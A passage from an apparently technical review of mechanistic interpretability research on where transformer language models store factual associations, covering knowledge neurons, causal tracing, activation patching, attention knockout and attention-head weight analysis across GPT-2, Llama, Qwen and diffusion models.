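The filter for shared neurons would not have solved this problem. It keeps neurons that recur across the wordings of a fact, and a neuron that is active on every prompt recurs most reliably. In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, so general-purpose neurons evidently did not dominate there. Balogh leaves open whether the original results reflect storage in BERT. The two models differ in that BERT sees the words on both sides of the blank.

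When Balogh set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average. He explains that these neurons push towards words like "the" and "in", and that without them the information supplied by attention comes through more clearly. This seems inconsistent with the score as Dai and colleagues define it, because a neuron that lowers the probability of the right answer should score below zero. The result would make sense if Balogh ranked neurons by absolute score, or if removing 20 at once has effects that single removals don't reveal.

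Balogh also added up the contributions of the other neurons in the last layer's MLP module, about 3,040 in all, on 160 factual prompts. The right answer ranked among the top ten words for only 18 prompts, mostly ones that left little choice, such as "300,000 km per", which the neurons completed with "second". For the prompt about France, the right answer, "Paris", ranked 6,092nd. Balogh concludes that this module adjusts an answer that is already there. His evidence covers only the last layer, and he accepts that MLP modules in the middle of the network may well promote the right answer.

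In newer models, too, a neuron can matter a great deal without storing a fact. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the true-or-false verdict, but they did so for statements in general, so they don't store the Space Needle's location or any other particular fact.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) summarises work by Yu and colleagues (2024) in which most MLP neurons could be removed without significantly changing the models' predictions on tasks such as question answering and fact checking. It treats this as evidence against the assumption that most of a model's knowledge is in these neurons. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each prediction needs a large share of them. But most neurons may be irrelevant to any one question, and McGrath and colleagues' experiments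 show that later layers can make up for much of a loss, so a stable prediction does not prove that the missing neurons held no knowledge.

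## MLP layers as the place of a fact

A whole MLP module can hold a fact that none of its neurons holds alone. Geva and colleagues treat each neuron as a separate memory entry, but Meng and colleagues treat the module's second matrix W as a single linear associative memory, which stores pairs of a key k and a value v. The key is the list of all the neurons' activations (6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL), and the value is the module's entire output. W holds a pair if W·k = v.

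In a module with three neurons, the Space Needle might activate neurons 1 and 2, giving the key (1, 1, 0), and the Eiffel Tower neurons 1 and 3, giving the key (1, 0, 1). To add 2 to the logit of "Seattle" for the Space Needle and 0 for the Eiffel Tower, the module can give the neurons weights of 2/3, 4/3 and −2/3, since 2/3 + 4/3 = 2 and 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. Neuron 1 promotes "Seattle" for both landmarks, and neuron 3 cancels this effect for the Eiffel Tower. A search for the Space Needle's knowledge neurons would miss neuron 3, which is inactive on that prompt, even though removing it would make the module promote "Seattle" for the Eiffel Tower. A matrix can store as many pairs of keys and outputs as it has neurons without error, provided that no key is a weighted sum of the others. It can store more pairs approximately.

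### Causal tracing

If facts take this form, the next question is which modules supply them and at which token. Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing to answer this. It runs the model on the same prompt in three ways.

1. Clean run. The model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual. The researcher records the probability of "Seattle" and saves every hidden state and every module's output.

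2. Corrupted run. Before the first layer, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The noise has a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. The words "is in downtown" stay intact. "Seattle" usually becomes much less likely.

3. Restored run. The subject has the same noise, but at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites the internal value with the one from the clean run. Everything that depends on this value then runs normally.

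With P as the probability of the right answer, two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, and restoring the hidden state at "le" after layer 15 brings it to 0.46. The total effect is 0.922 and the indirect effect is 0.459, so restoring this one vector recovers about half of the probability lost to the noise. The researcher repeats the restored run for every layer and token position, 336 times for this prompt in GPT-2 XL, to map where restoring a clean value raises the probability. Meng and colleagues averaged each value over ten draws of noise.

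### An early and a late site in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicts correctly. The average probability of the right answer was about 27% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring clean hidden states during the corrupted run raised this probability in two regions of the map. The late site, in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, was expected, because the model's prediction is computed from that position. The early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, was a new finding. The table gives the peaks at the early site.

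| Restored at the last subject token | How much at once | Peak average indirect effect | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | One vector, after layer 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| MLP outputs | Ten adjacent layers | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Attention outputs | Ten adjacent layers | 1.6 points | 9% |

Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring ten attention modules around layer 32 gained about 8 points. The shares don't add up to 100% and don't need to, since the late attention modules may be copying what the early MLP modules wrote.

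A hidden state includes what all the earlier layers added, so these numbers don't establish that the facts are stored at layer 15. An earlier layer, such as layer 4 or layer 12, could have added them. The curve must also eventually fall, wherever the facts are stored, because a restored state at "le" can influence the prediction only if a head in some later layer copies it to the end of the prompt. At higher layers, fewer such heads remain, and more of the heads below have already copied the noisy version. After the top layer, restoring "le" has exactly zero effect, whatever the vector contains.

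The MLP figure isolates what the MLP modules add, but only for ten of them together. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of one module at a time, the effects were generally negligible, so they restored a window of modules from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it. The peak plotted at layer 17 is therefore the combined effect of the modules in layers 13 to 22, which make up a fifth of the network's MLP modules and contain 64,000 neurons.

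The averages also don't show how much facts vary. The best window for each text raised the probability to 23.6% on average, almost the clean value, while the best single location for all texts raised it only to 15.0%. Some of this difference is due to chance, since the maximum of many noisy values overstates the effect, but some reflects real differences in which token matters most. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died.

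### The localised factual association hypothesis

From these traces, Meng and colleagues proposed the localised factual association hypothesis to explain how GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. At the last token of the subject, each middle-layer MLP module takes in a state that identifies the subject, and adds memorised properties of that subject to the residual stream. These properties accumulate over the middle layers, and attention heads in higher layers copy the sum to the last token of the prompt. The hypothesis therefore places facts in the middle-layer MLP modules as they process the subject's last token.

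In a left-to-right model, the state at "le", the end of "Needle", can't depend on later words, so the MLP modules process "Space Needle" without any information that the prompt will ask for a location. They would have to write the city, the type of building and any other properties they store for it into the state, and later layers would select the relevant one. The modules would then store something closer to a bundle of properties for each subject than to separate triples.

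As part of the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues also conjecture that the middle layers have no special roles and that any one of their MLP modules could hold any fact equally well. They base this on another group's earlier finding that exchanging the order of transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little. People who cite "layer 15" tend to forget this conjecture. If it is right, facts in general have no single layer where they are stored, and the hypothesis is about a range of layers. The conjecture only concerns where a fact could be stored, so a particular fact may in practice be in one of these modules or spread over all of them.

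The reasoning from the traces to the hypothesis goes through these steps:

1. Restoring the middle MLP outputs at the last subject token brings back the answer.
2. So these modules compute the answer from the subject.
3. So the weights of these modules hold the fact.

Each step needs its own evidence.

### How much of the answer comes back

The MLP peak is about a third of the total effect. Meng and colleagues checked that it did not depend on the details of the noise, though all these checks used random noise. Other noise distributions gave similar maps with smaller effects, as did adding noise to the token after the subject.

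Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it by another of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Using 145 pairs of prompts, they restored windows of five MLP modules in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. They found the familiar peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was barely visible with replacement, whether they measured probabilities or logits. Over a range of window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

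Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states it never encountered in training and so breaks mechanisms unrelated to the missing information. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and a task with no stored facts. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain heads copy the right name, "Mary", to the end. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed. With noise, the heads divided their attention, 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention recovered almost all of the output after a swap but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement even gave a sharper peak than noise.

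Noise and replacement should also give different results because they remove different information. Noise removes everything about the subject, including that it is a building. Restored MLP outputs can then raise the probability of "Seattle" just by bringing back the information that the subject is a landmark, which already favours names of cities. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum keeps that information and removes only what separates Paris from Rome. Replacement is therefore the better test for locating the fact itself, and it gives weaker evidence than noise does for the middle MLP modules.

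Which words are corrupted also matters. *PRISM Edit* (2026) traces 500 facts that change over time, such as who holds an office in a given year, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It adds noise to the subject in one set of runs and to the date in another. Noise on the subject alone would show only how the network uses the subject.

Even the prominence of the last subject token depends partly on how one measures the answer. Zhang and Nanda divided the summed MLP effects at the last subject token by those at the middle subject tokens.

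| Corruption | Ratio when measured in probability | Ratio when measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under the noise corruption that Meng and colleagues used, the middle tokens had the larger total effect once the measure was the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure to probability because a probability near zero can't fall much further, so using it can hide components that work against the right answer.

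### What a window adds

Zhang and Nanda also restored several MLP modules at once and compared the gain with the sum of the gains from restoring each module alone. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, restoring the modules at once gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

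A window can exaggerate in this way even if the layers do not cooperate at all. Suppose the restoration that raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.46 consisted of ten MLP outputs. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), this is a rise from −6.91 to −0.16. If each module contributed a tenth of that rise, restoring one alone would raise the probability from 0.001 to about 0.002. Ten such gains add up to about 0.01, while restoring the whole window adds 0.459. Each module adds the same amount to the log-odds in both experiments, and the difference arises when the softmax converts logits to probabilities.

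The measured ratios are much smaller than in this example, presumably because the average fact still has a probability of several per cent after corruption. But the softmax can't fully explain them, since the effect of restoring a window usually exceeded the sum of the single-layer effects by at least 20% across the measures and corruptions that Zhang and Nanda tried, including logit differences. They suggest that restoring adjacent layers together also keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them, and that several layers may jointly perform a computation that none of them completes alone. They recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small, as they were for Meng and colleagues. However, a window contains only adjacent layers, and a fact might depend on layers that are far apart, such as 6 and 20. *Multi-component Causal Tracing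 in Large Language Models* (2026) extends tracing to several components at once.

Restoring the middle MLP outputs recovers the answer only partly, and only when a group of modules is restored together. The recovery is much clearer when the prompt was corrupted with noise than when its subject was changed.

### Whether the MLP modules compute the answer

The clean output of an MLP module, such as the one at layer 17, depends on a clean input to which all the lower layers contributed, so restoring that output can't show where the answer originated. Meng and colleagues therefore added an experiment in which they severed the MLP modules from the path of the restored state.

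In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", Meng et al. (2022) froze the MLP modules at the last subject token at their values from the corrupted run, so that restoring a hidden state from the clean run could no longer change their output. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had no effect on the prediction, while restoring one in the higher layers kept most of its effect. The transition occurred in the middle layers. They found no such transition when they froze the attention modules in the same way.

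This is the best evidence in the paper that the MLP modules do something necessary between identifying the subject and supplying the answer. However, the experiment fixes MLP modules over many layers at once, so the result applies to them as a group. The fixed values may also push the residual stream towards some other subject, because the modules computed them from a noisy subject. In that case, part of the lost effect comes from this interference rather than from the missing contribution. Fixing the outputs at an average value, or at values for another landmark, would help to separate these two causes.

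### Whether their weights hold the fact

A module can compute an answer without storing the fact. In a hypothetical network, the first MLP modules turn "Space Needle" into an internal code for things in Seattle, and the middle modules turn this code into a form that heads can copy. Restoring the middle modules' outputs brings back "Seattle", and severing the MLP modules removes the effect of low-layer states. But the middle modules' weights contain nothing about the Space Needle and would process any other sight in Seattle the same way. The weights that link the Space Needle to Seattle are in the first layers.

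If a network divided the labour of recalling a fact between its first and middle layers, restoring the first MLP modules would also bring back the answer, so a trace should show an effect there, as it does in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda found large effects in the first three layers but set them aside because the first MLP module strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task. That is a sensible reason not to call the module a site of factual recall, but it means the traces can't rule out such a division of labour.

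Tracing can also miss a place where a fact is stored. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports traces of language models and of LLaVA-style vision models built on top of them. All the language models showed an early site at the entity's tokens and a late site at the end of the prompt, but the vision models showed only the late site. Each vision model contains a language model that recalls facts in its early MLP modules when it works from text. Unless the additional training erased these facts, the weights still hold them, but a trace of the vision model finds no early site because the computation does not use those modules. Tracing locates recall on a particular input. Testing whether the weights hold the fact requires an experiment on the weights, which Meng and colleagues attempted by editing a single middle module.

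### Top layers or middle layers

Dai and colleagues located most knowledge neurons in BERT's topmost layers. A year later, Meng and colleagues located factual recall in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The experiments have very little in common, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | Dai and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base: 12 layers, sees the text on both sides of the blank | GPT-2 XL: 48 layers, sees only the text to the left |
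| Token position | The blank | All positions, with the MLP peak at the last subject token |
| Intervention | Raise an activation from zero to its actual value in an intact prompt | Restore clean outputs after adding noise to the subject |
| Unit | One neuron | Ten adjacent MLP modules |
| Main result | Topmost layers | Layers 13 to 22 |

The position searched may matter most, because it limits which layers can appear important. At the subject's last token, the top MLP layer can't affect the answer, since no later attention head can move its output to another position. At the blank, the lowest layers have little information about the subject, since attention has only begun to bring it in. A search at the subject will therefore favour lower layers and a search at the blank higher ones, even for the same fact in the same network. Both results could be right if middle modules add "Seattle" to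 the representation of the Space Needle and top-layer neurons at the end of the prompt help turn it into the next word.

Position can't explain everything, though. Meng and colleagues also traced the end of the prompt, where they found mainly attention. Dai and colleagues had left attention out of their search.

Even within a single model, where a fact appears to be stored depends on the intervention and the unit. Meng and colleagues applied integrated gradients, the technique behind knowledge neurons, to the hidden states and module outputs of GPT-2 XL. The maps were scattered, and neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP modules stood out. They concluded that causal tracing was the more informative method. An equally fair reading is that the middle-layer result depends on causal tracing.

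The location also depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues applied one attribution method to two multilingual models, they found the neurons mainly in the last layers of BERT but in early, middle and last layers of the GPT model. Some of the disagreement is therefore probably because BERT fills in blanks while GPT continues a text.

### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models are a good test of how much that difference matters. Like BERT, they learn to recover hidden tokens from the text on both sides. They generate text by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps. Unlike BERT-base, current masked diffusion models have billions of parameters and closely related left-to-right counterparts.

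In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) applied the tracing procedure of Meng and colleagues to two pairs of instruction-tuned models. They paired LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, with Llama-3-8B, and the diffusion model Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights it started from. They added noise to the subject and used windows of ten layers for MLP and attention modules. For the diffusion models, they also added eight blanks to the prompt and measured the probability of the right answer at the first blank.

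All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP modules of the early to middle layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in the attention modules. Dream might have inherited this pattern from Qwen. LLaDA has no such ancestor, so its early site is better evidence that attending to both sides of a blank doesn't move factual recall to the top layers, at least as measured by causal tracing. This makes it more likely that the top-layer result for BERT is due in good part to scoring only the neurons at the blank.

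Park and Jo used two further methods on the diffusion models. One multiplies each MLP output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and is related to the attribution method of Dai and colleagues. The other sets the MLP outputs in a ten-layer window to zero to test whether they are necessary. Both ranked the layers in nearly the same order as tracing did, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. Gradients worked better here than in GPT-2 XL, perhaps because Park and Jo averaged over many facts and over whole modules, whereas the scattered maps for GPT-2 XL were for single prompts.

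The early site was much weaker in the diffusion models. Models that give facts lower probabilities tend to have weaker peaks, so Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave a similar clean probability. For three of their nine probability ranges, the table shows the share of the lost probability that the best restoration at the early site recovered.

| Clean probability of the answer | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
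|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The diffusion model was below its partner in every range. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. A plausible reason is how the two kinds of model process text. In a left-to-right model, "le" is the first position where the whole name "Space Needle" is available, so the lookup cannot happen earlier. In a diffusion model, "Space" can also receive information from "Needle", so every token of the subject can take part in the lookup, and restoring just one of them recovers less.

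Three more pairs of models showed the same general pattern. In five of the six models, the MLP effect was strongest at the last subject token. In the sixth, a small diffusion model called DiffuGPT-m with 355 million parameters, it was strongest at the first subject token.

Tracing with a ten-layer window is less precise in these models than in GPT-2 XL. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so one window covers more than a third of the network, and such a trace can't locate a fact much more precisely than "early to middle" layers.

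### Traces of other recent models

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) returns to the Space Needle prompt with six Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Only the largest gave a usable trace, because the others assigned "Seattle" almost no probability even in the clean run, where no noise was added. In the 12-billion-parameter model, restoring the hidden state in the earlier group of layers recovered much of the probability at any of the three subject tokens, "Space", "Need" or "le". This fits poorly with a lookup that happens specifically at the last subject token. However, the result comes from one prompt in one model, and restoring the hidden state at "Space" can help simply because later tokens then receive uncorrupted information about that word.

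The most direct challenge to the MLP account comes from a larger comparison, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025). Choe and colleagues traced 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the models predicted correctly. In the GPT and Llama models they present as typical, the early MLP modules had the largest effects at the last subject token. In the Qwen model, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the early attention modules stood out, and the effect was concentrated in a single layer. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store facts mainly in early attention.

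Their severing experiment suggests the opposite. They severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the average indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Loss after severing attention | Loss after severing MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.14% | 83.60% |

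By this test, the Qwen-based models depend on their MLP modules about as heavily as Llama does, and hardly at all on the attention layers that had looked important. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to a weakness of severing. They argue that information blocked in one attention layer can take another route, while information blocked in an MLP module cannot. They therefore set the updates of five consecutive layers at the last subject token to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. Blocking early attention in the Qwen-based models substantially reduced this count.

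But we would expect this drop even if attention stored no facts. The token "le" doesn't identify the Space Needle, so early attention has to bring in "Space" and "Need" before any module can look up the tower. Without that attention, the lookup fails wherever the facts are stored. This also explains the restoration result, because a clean attention output passes the assembled name to the MLP modules above. Severing those modules destroys most of the effect, which would be odd if the attention layer had already supplied the fact. The experiments are therefore good evidence that early attention is necessary in Qwen, but they give little reason to think it stores the facts.

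The difference between model families also has exceptions. In the full results, the Qwen models generally show contributions from both attention and MLP modules. GPT-2 Large also shows an early attention effect, and blocking early attention causes a clear drop in Llama-3.2-3B. Meng and colleagues had seen more early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2, and thought that having fewer layers might force the first two to gather the name quickly. But Choe and colleagues found no clear attention effect in the restoration traces of several models with few layers, including GPT-2 small, so depth alone doesn't explain it. The DeepSeek models in the comparison are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further to imitate its own R1 model. They generally resembled the family they were built on, which suggests that the pattern comes from the base model and survives the further training.

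Park and Jo also found an effect of early attention in Qwen2.5-7B and Dream, but it was weaker than the effect at an MLP site. The two groups used Qwen models of different sizes in their main experiments, so each may be right about the model it tested.

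## Attention heads: moving facts or holding them

Meng and colleagues hypothesise that attention heads only carry to the end of the prompt what the MLP modules have written at "le". But heads also multiply whatever they carry by their own weights, so a head could read "Space Needle" and write "Seattle" even if the state it read contained nothing about Seattle.

The output of a head at position i is

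output(i) = Σ A(i, p) · x(p) · W_V · W_O

Here A(i, p) is the attention weight on position p, x(p) is the residual stream there, and the sum runs over position i and all earlier positions. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, act together as a single matrix, W_VO. In GPT-2 XL, this matrix maps a vector of 1,600 numbers to another of the same size through an intermediate vector of only 64.

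Suppose one direction in the residual stream identifies the Space Needle and another promotes the word "Seattle". If W_VO maps the "Seattle" direction to itself, the head copies, and it writes "Seattle" only if an earlier part of the model has supplied that direction. If W_VO maps the Space Needle direction to the "Seattle" direction, the head's own weights hold the fact. In an intermediate case, the head converts an internal code for things in Seattle into the word but holds nothing specific to the Space Needle.

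All three heads would attend to "le" and raise the logit of "Seattle" by the same amount, so their attention patterns and direct effects don't distinguish them.

### Where information crosses to the last token

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used attention knockout to trace how information flows through the model. This method sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity, so the softmax gives that connection a weight of zero. Unlike causal tracing, which finds states that carry useful information, knockout finds the layers where that information moves from one position to another.

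They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and kept only facts that the model predicted correctly. They blocked the last token's attention to certain words within a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the prompt.

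Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to facts, because the subject often includes the first token of the prompt, and blocking attention to that token does a lot of damage in these models whatever it is. When Geva and colleagues blocked the subject but left attention to the first position intact, the largest drop was 40%, and the peaks stayed in the same places.

Most of the subject's information came from its last token. When the prompt's last position could attend to only that one of the subject's tokens, the prediction usually stayed intact, while blocking that token typically reduced the prediction's probability by 50% to 100%. Knockout can't rule out indirect routes, though. If "is" has already picked up information about the Space Needle, "downtown" can still get that information from "is" when its connection to "le" is blocked.

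### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the state at the subject's last token to see what information was available there to the prompt's last token. They measured the share of the 50 highest-scoring words that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This share, called the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, it was 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings, before the first layer.

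Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP modules to zero at this position reduced the attributes rate in layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention modules reduced it by less than 30%. This supports the view that early MLP modules enrich the subject with associated information, and it gives the lower layers a larger role than causal tracing had.

However, words related to a subject do not always express facts about it. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the state for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, promoted "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The attributes rate would count "Bangkok" as a success if some paragraph about Sukarno mentioned the city. The experiment therefore shows that MLP modules bring in material on the right topic, but not that they store facts as triples.

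Geva and colleagues next looked for the layers where the answer appears at the end of the prompt. They recorded an "extraction event" whenever the word a module's output promoted most was the model's final prediction. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one such event.

| Module and connections | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all connections open | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
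| Attention, non-subject positions blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention, only the subject's last token and the prompt's last token open | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| MLP, all connections open | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Attention modules extract the answer about twice as often as MLP modules, mostly in the upper layers. But in more than a quarter of the prompts, an attention module still promoted the answer without attending directly to the subject. Either the representations of other words already contained information about the subject, or the relation was enough for a good guess.

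These experiments led to a three-step account of recall. Early MLP modules enrich the representation at the subject's last token, the relation reaches the last token of the prompt, and attention heads there use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject. Extraction depends on the enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention modules subject representations from early layers instead of the current layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

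At extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the logit-lens reading of the subject and first in the attention output, although the term "extraction" suggests that the answer was already in the subject's state. Geva and colleagues take this as evidence that attention does more than pass on the subject's top word. It doesn't show that the heads supply the fact, because the logit lens only finds information that already points towards the output word. The state could contain a prominent internal code for Seattle while "Seattle" ranked 1,000th, and a head could then merely translate that code into the word.

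### Associations in the heads' own weights

To test whether heads hold facts, one has to look at W_VO itself. Geva and colleagues placed it between two copies of the embedding matrix E, which gives a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary:

G = Eᵀ · W_VO · E

The row for "iPod" shows how strongly the head would promote each word if it received the bare embedding of "iPod". For each extraction event, Geva and colleagues checked whether the answer was among the top ten entries in the row for any of the subject's tokens. They found a head with such a mapping in 30.2% of events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their matrices linked hundreds of pairs, such as Chicago with Illinois and Helsinki with Finnish.

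This is direct evidence that attention weights hold associations, but some associations would pass the test by chance. If the test covers the 25 heads of one layer and a subject has four tokens, the answer could appear in up to 1,000 places, and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. A random word would pass about 2% of the time, and a common country or city would pass more often. The pass rate for wrong answers of the same kind, such as other cities, would be a better comparison.

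Many of the associations are also looser than facts. One head links "iPod" to "Apple", which is a fact about the product, but another produces "Amsterdam" for the theologian Philippus van Limborch because it links the token "van" to Dutch places. The answer happens to be right, but the head would make the same link for anyone with "van" in their name.

The test can also miss facts. No single token of "Space Needle" identifies the tower, so if a head linked the full name to "Seattle", no row in this table would show it. The figures of 30% and 39% are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds on the true share of facts held in heads.

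### Heads whose contributions add up

In the three-step account, the relation acts as a query that selects one attribute of the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of the selection works by addition instead. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B and wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations.

A head's output is a sum over positions, so they could work out how much of its direct effect on the answer came from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's. They called a head a subject head for a relation if the subject's share was on average more than ten times the relation's, and a relation head if it was the other way round. They called the rest mixed heads.

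Subject heads promote attributes of the subject, and can do so even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. One head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt asks for his country. Relation heads promote many answers of the right type, such as cities when the prompt asks for a capital. Mixed heads do both. The MLP modules at the last token also mostly promote all the suitable answers.

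The correct answer scores highest because both groups of heads raise its logit. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Spain". Either group alone would leave a tie. Together they add 4 for "Italy" and 2 for each of the other words, so "Italy" has a 79% probability if these are the only candidates and their logits were otherwise equal.

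Chughtai and colleagues estimated that subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP modules 30%. These figures exclude several components that suppress the answer. They also removed each group's direct contribution to the output while keeping the outputs of later layers fixed. The table shows how much this raised the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, for four relations.

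| Relation | Loss before | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLP removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

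A large ablation effect is poor evidence that a head stores a particular triple. For countries, ablating the relation heads lowers a typical probability of the correct answer from 60% to under 2%, which would make them the leading candidates for where the model stores the Colosseum's country. But they contribute almost the same list of countries when the subject is the Eiffel Tower. They hold knowledge of what counts as a country, which the model needs to answer but which doesn't include the fact about the Colosseum.

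The subject heads are better candidates for holding facts. Chughtai and colleagues applied the W_VO matrices of several of them to the enriched states of various subjects and listed the words each head promoted most. A country head gave "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum and "India" for the Taj Mahal. Another gave "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, apparently because his surname is also a country. A third gave "Swedish" ahead of "Danish" for the physicist Niels Bohr. These errors suggest rough associations of place and name rather than a list of facts about people. Because the inputs were already enriched, even the correct outputs don't show whether the head stored the country or extracted it from the state.

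Chughtai and colleagues did find the query-based selection that the three-step account describes. One head attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city. But they saw only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and considered the mechanism relatively unimportant in their data.

The division into types may also depend on model size. In Pythia-6.9B, one relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's words. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped those words from attending to the subject, the head went back to promoting the same sports for everybody. It had evidently picked up information about the subject that an earlier head had moved to the relation's position. A head can therefore depend on the subject without attending to it, and attention knockout can miss this kind of indirect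 route.

### Heads that pass on the name

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a different order from the three-step account. They tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", using 15 wordings and 15 countries. In their account, heads move the country's name to the end of the prompt, and an MLP module there turns it into the capital. The lookup therefore happens after the move, whereas in the three-step account the MLP modules work on the subject before the heads read it.

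The heads with the largest positive effects on the answer were L9H8 (head 8 in layer 9) and L10H0, with layers and heads counted from zero. Both attended mainly to the country. The more they attended to it, the more their output pointed towards the country's own name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. At the last token, the logit lens showed the country gaining probability in layer 9 and the capital overtaking it only after the MLP module in layer 10.

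L10H0 fits the description of a head that only passes on the name. Its W_VO matrix did not generally turn countries into capitals, and the head was active on many unrelated tasks. L9H8's matrix, however, promoted some correct capitals when given only a country's embedding. Lv and colleagues conclude that L9H8 does part of the lookup itself and that the MLP module in layer 10 does most of it.

The evidence for that module is indirect. Its output had an average cosine similarity below 0.05 with both "France" and "Paris". Lv and colleagues therefore split the output into multiples of what the heads had written, a multiple of the incoming residual stream, and a remainder b. They projected b onto the plane that contains the output vectors for the country and its capital, where it pointed almost exactly from the country to the capital. Its cosine similarity with that direction was 0.946, compared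 with 0.361 for the full MLP output. The 0.946 is less striking than it sounds, because even a random vector would average about 0.64 in such a plane, ignoring the sign.

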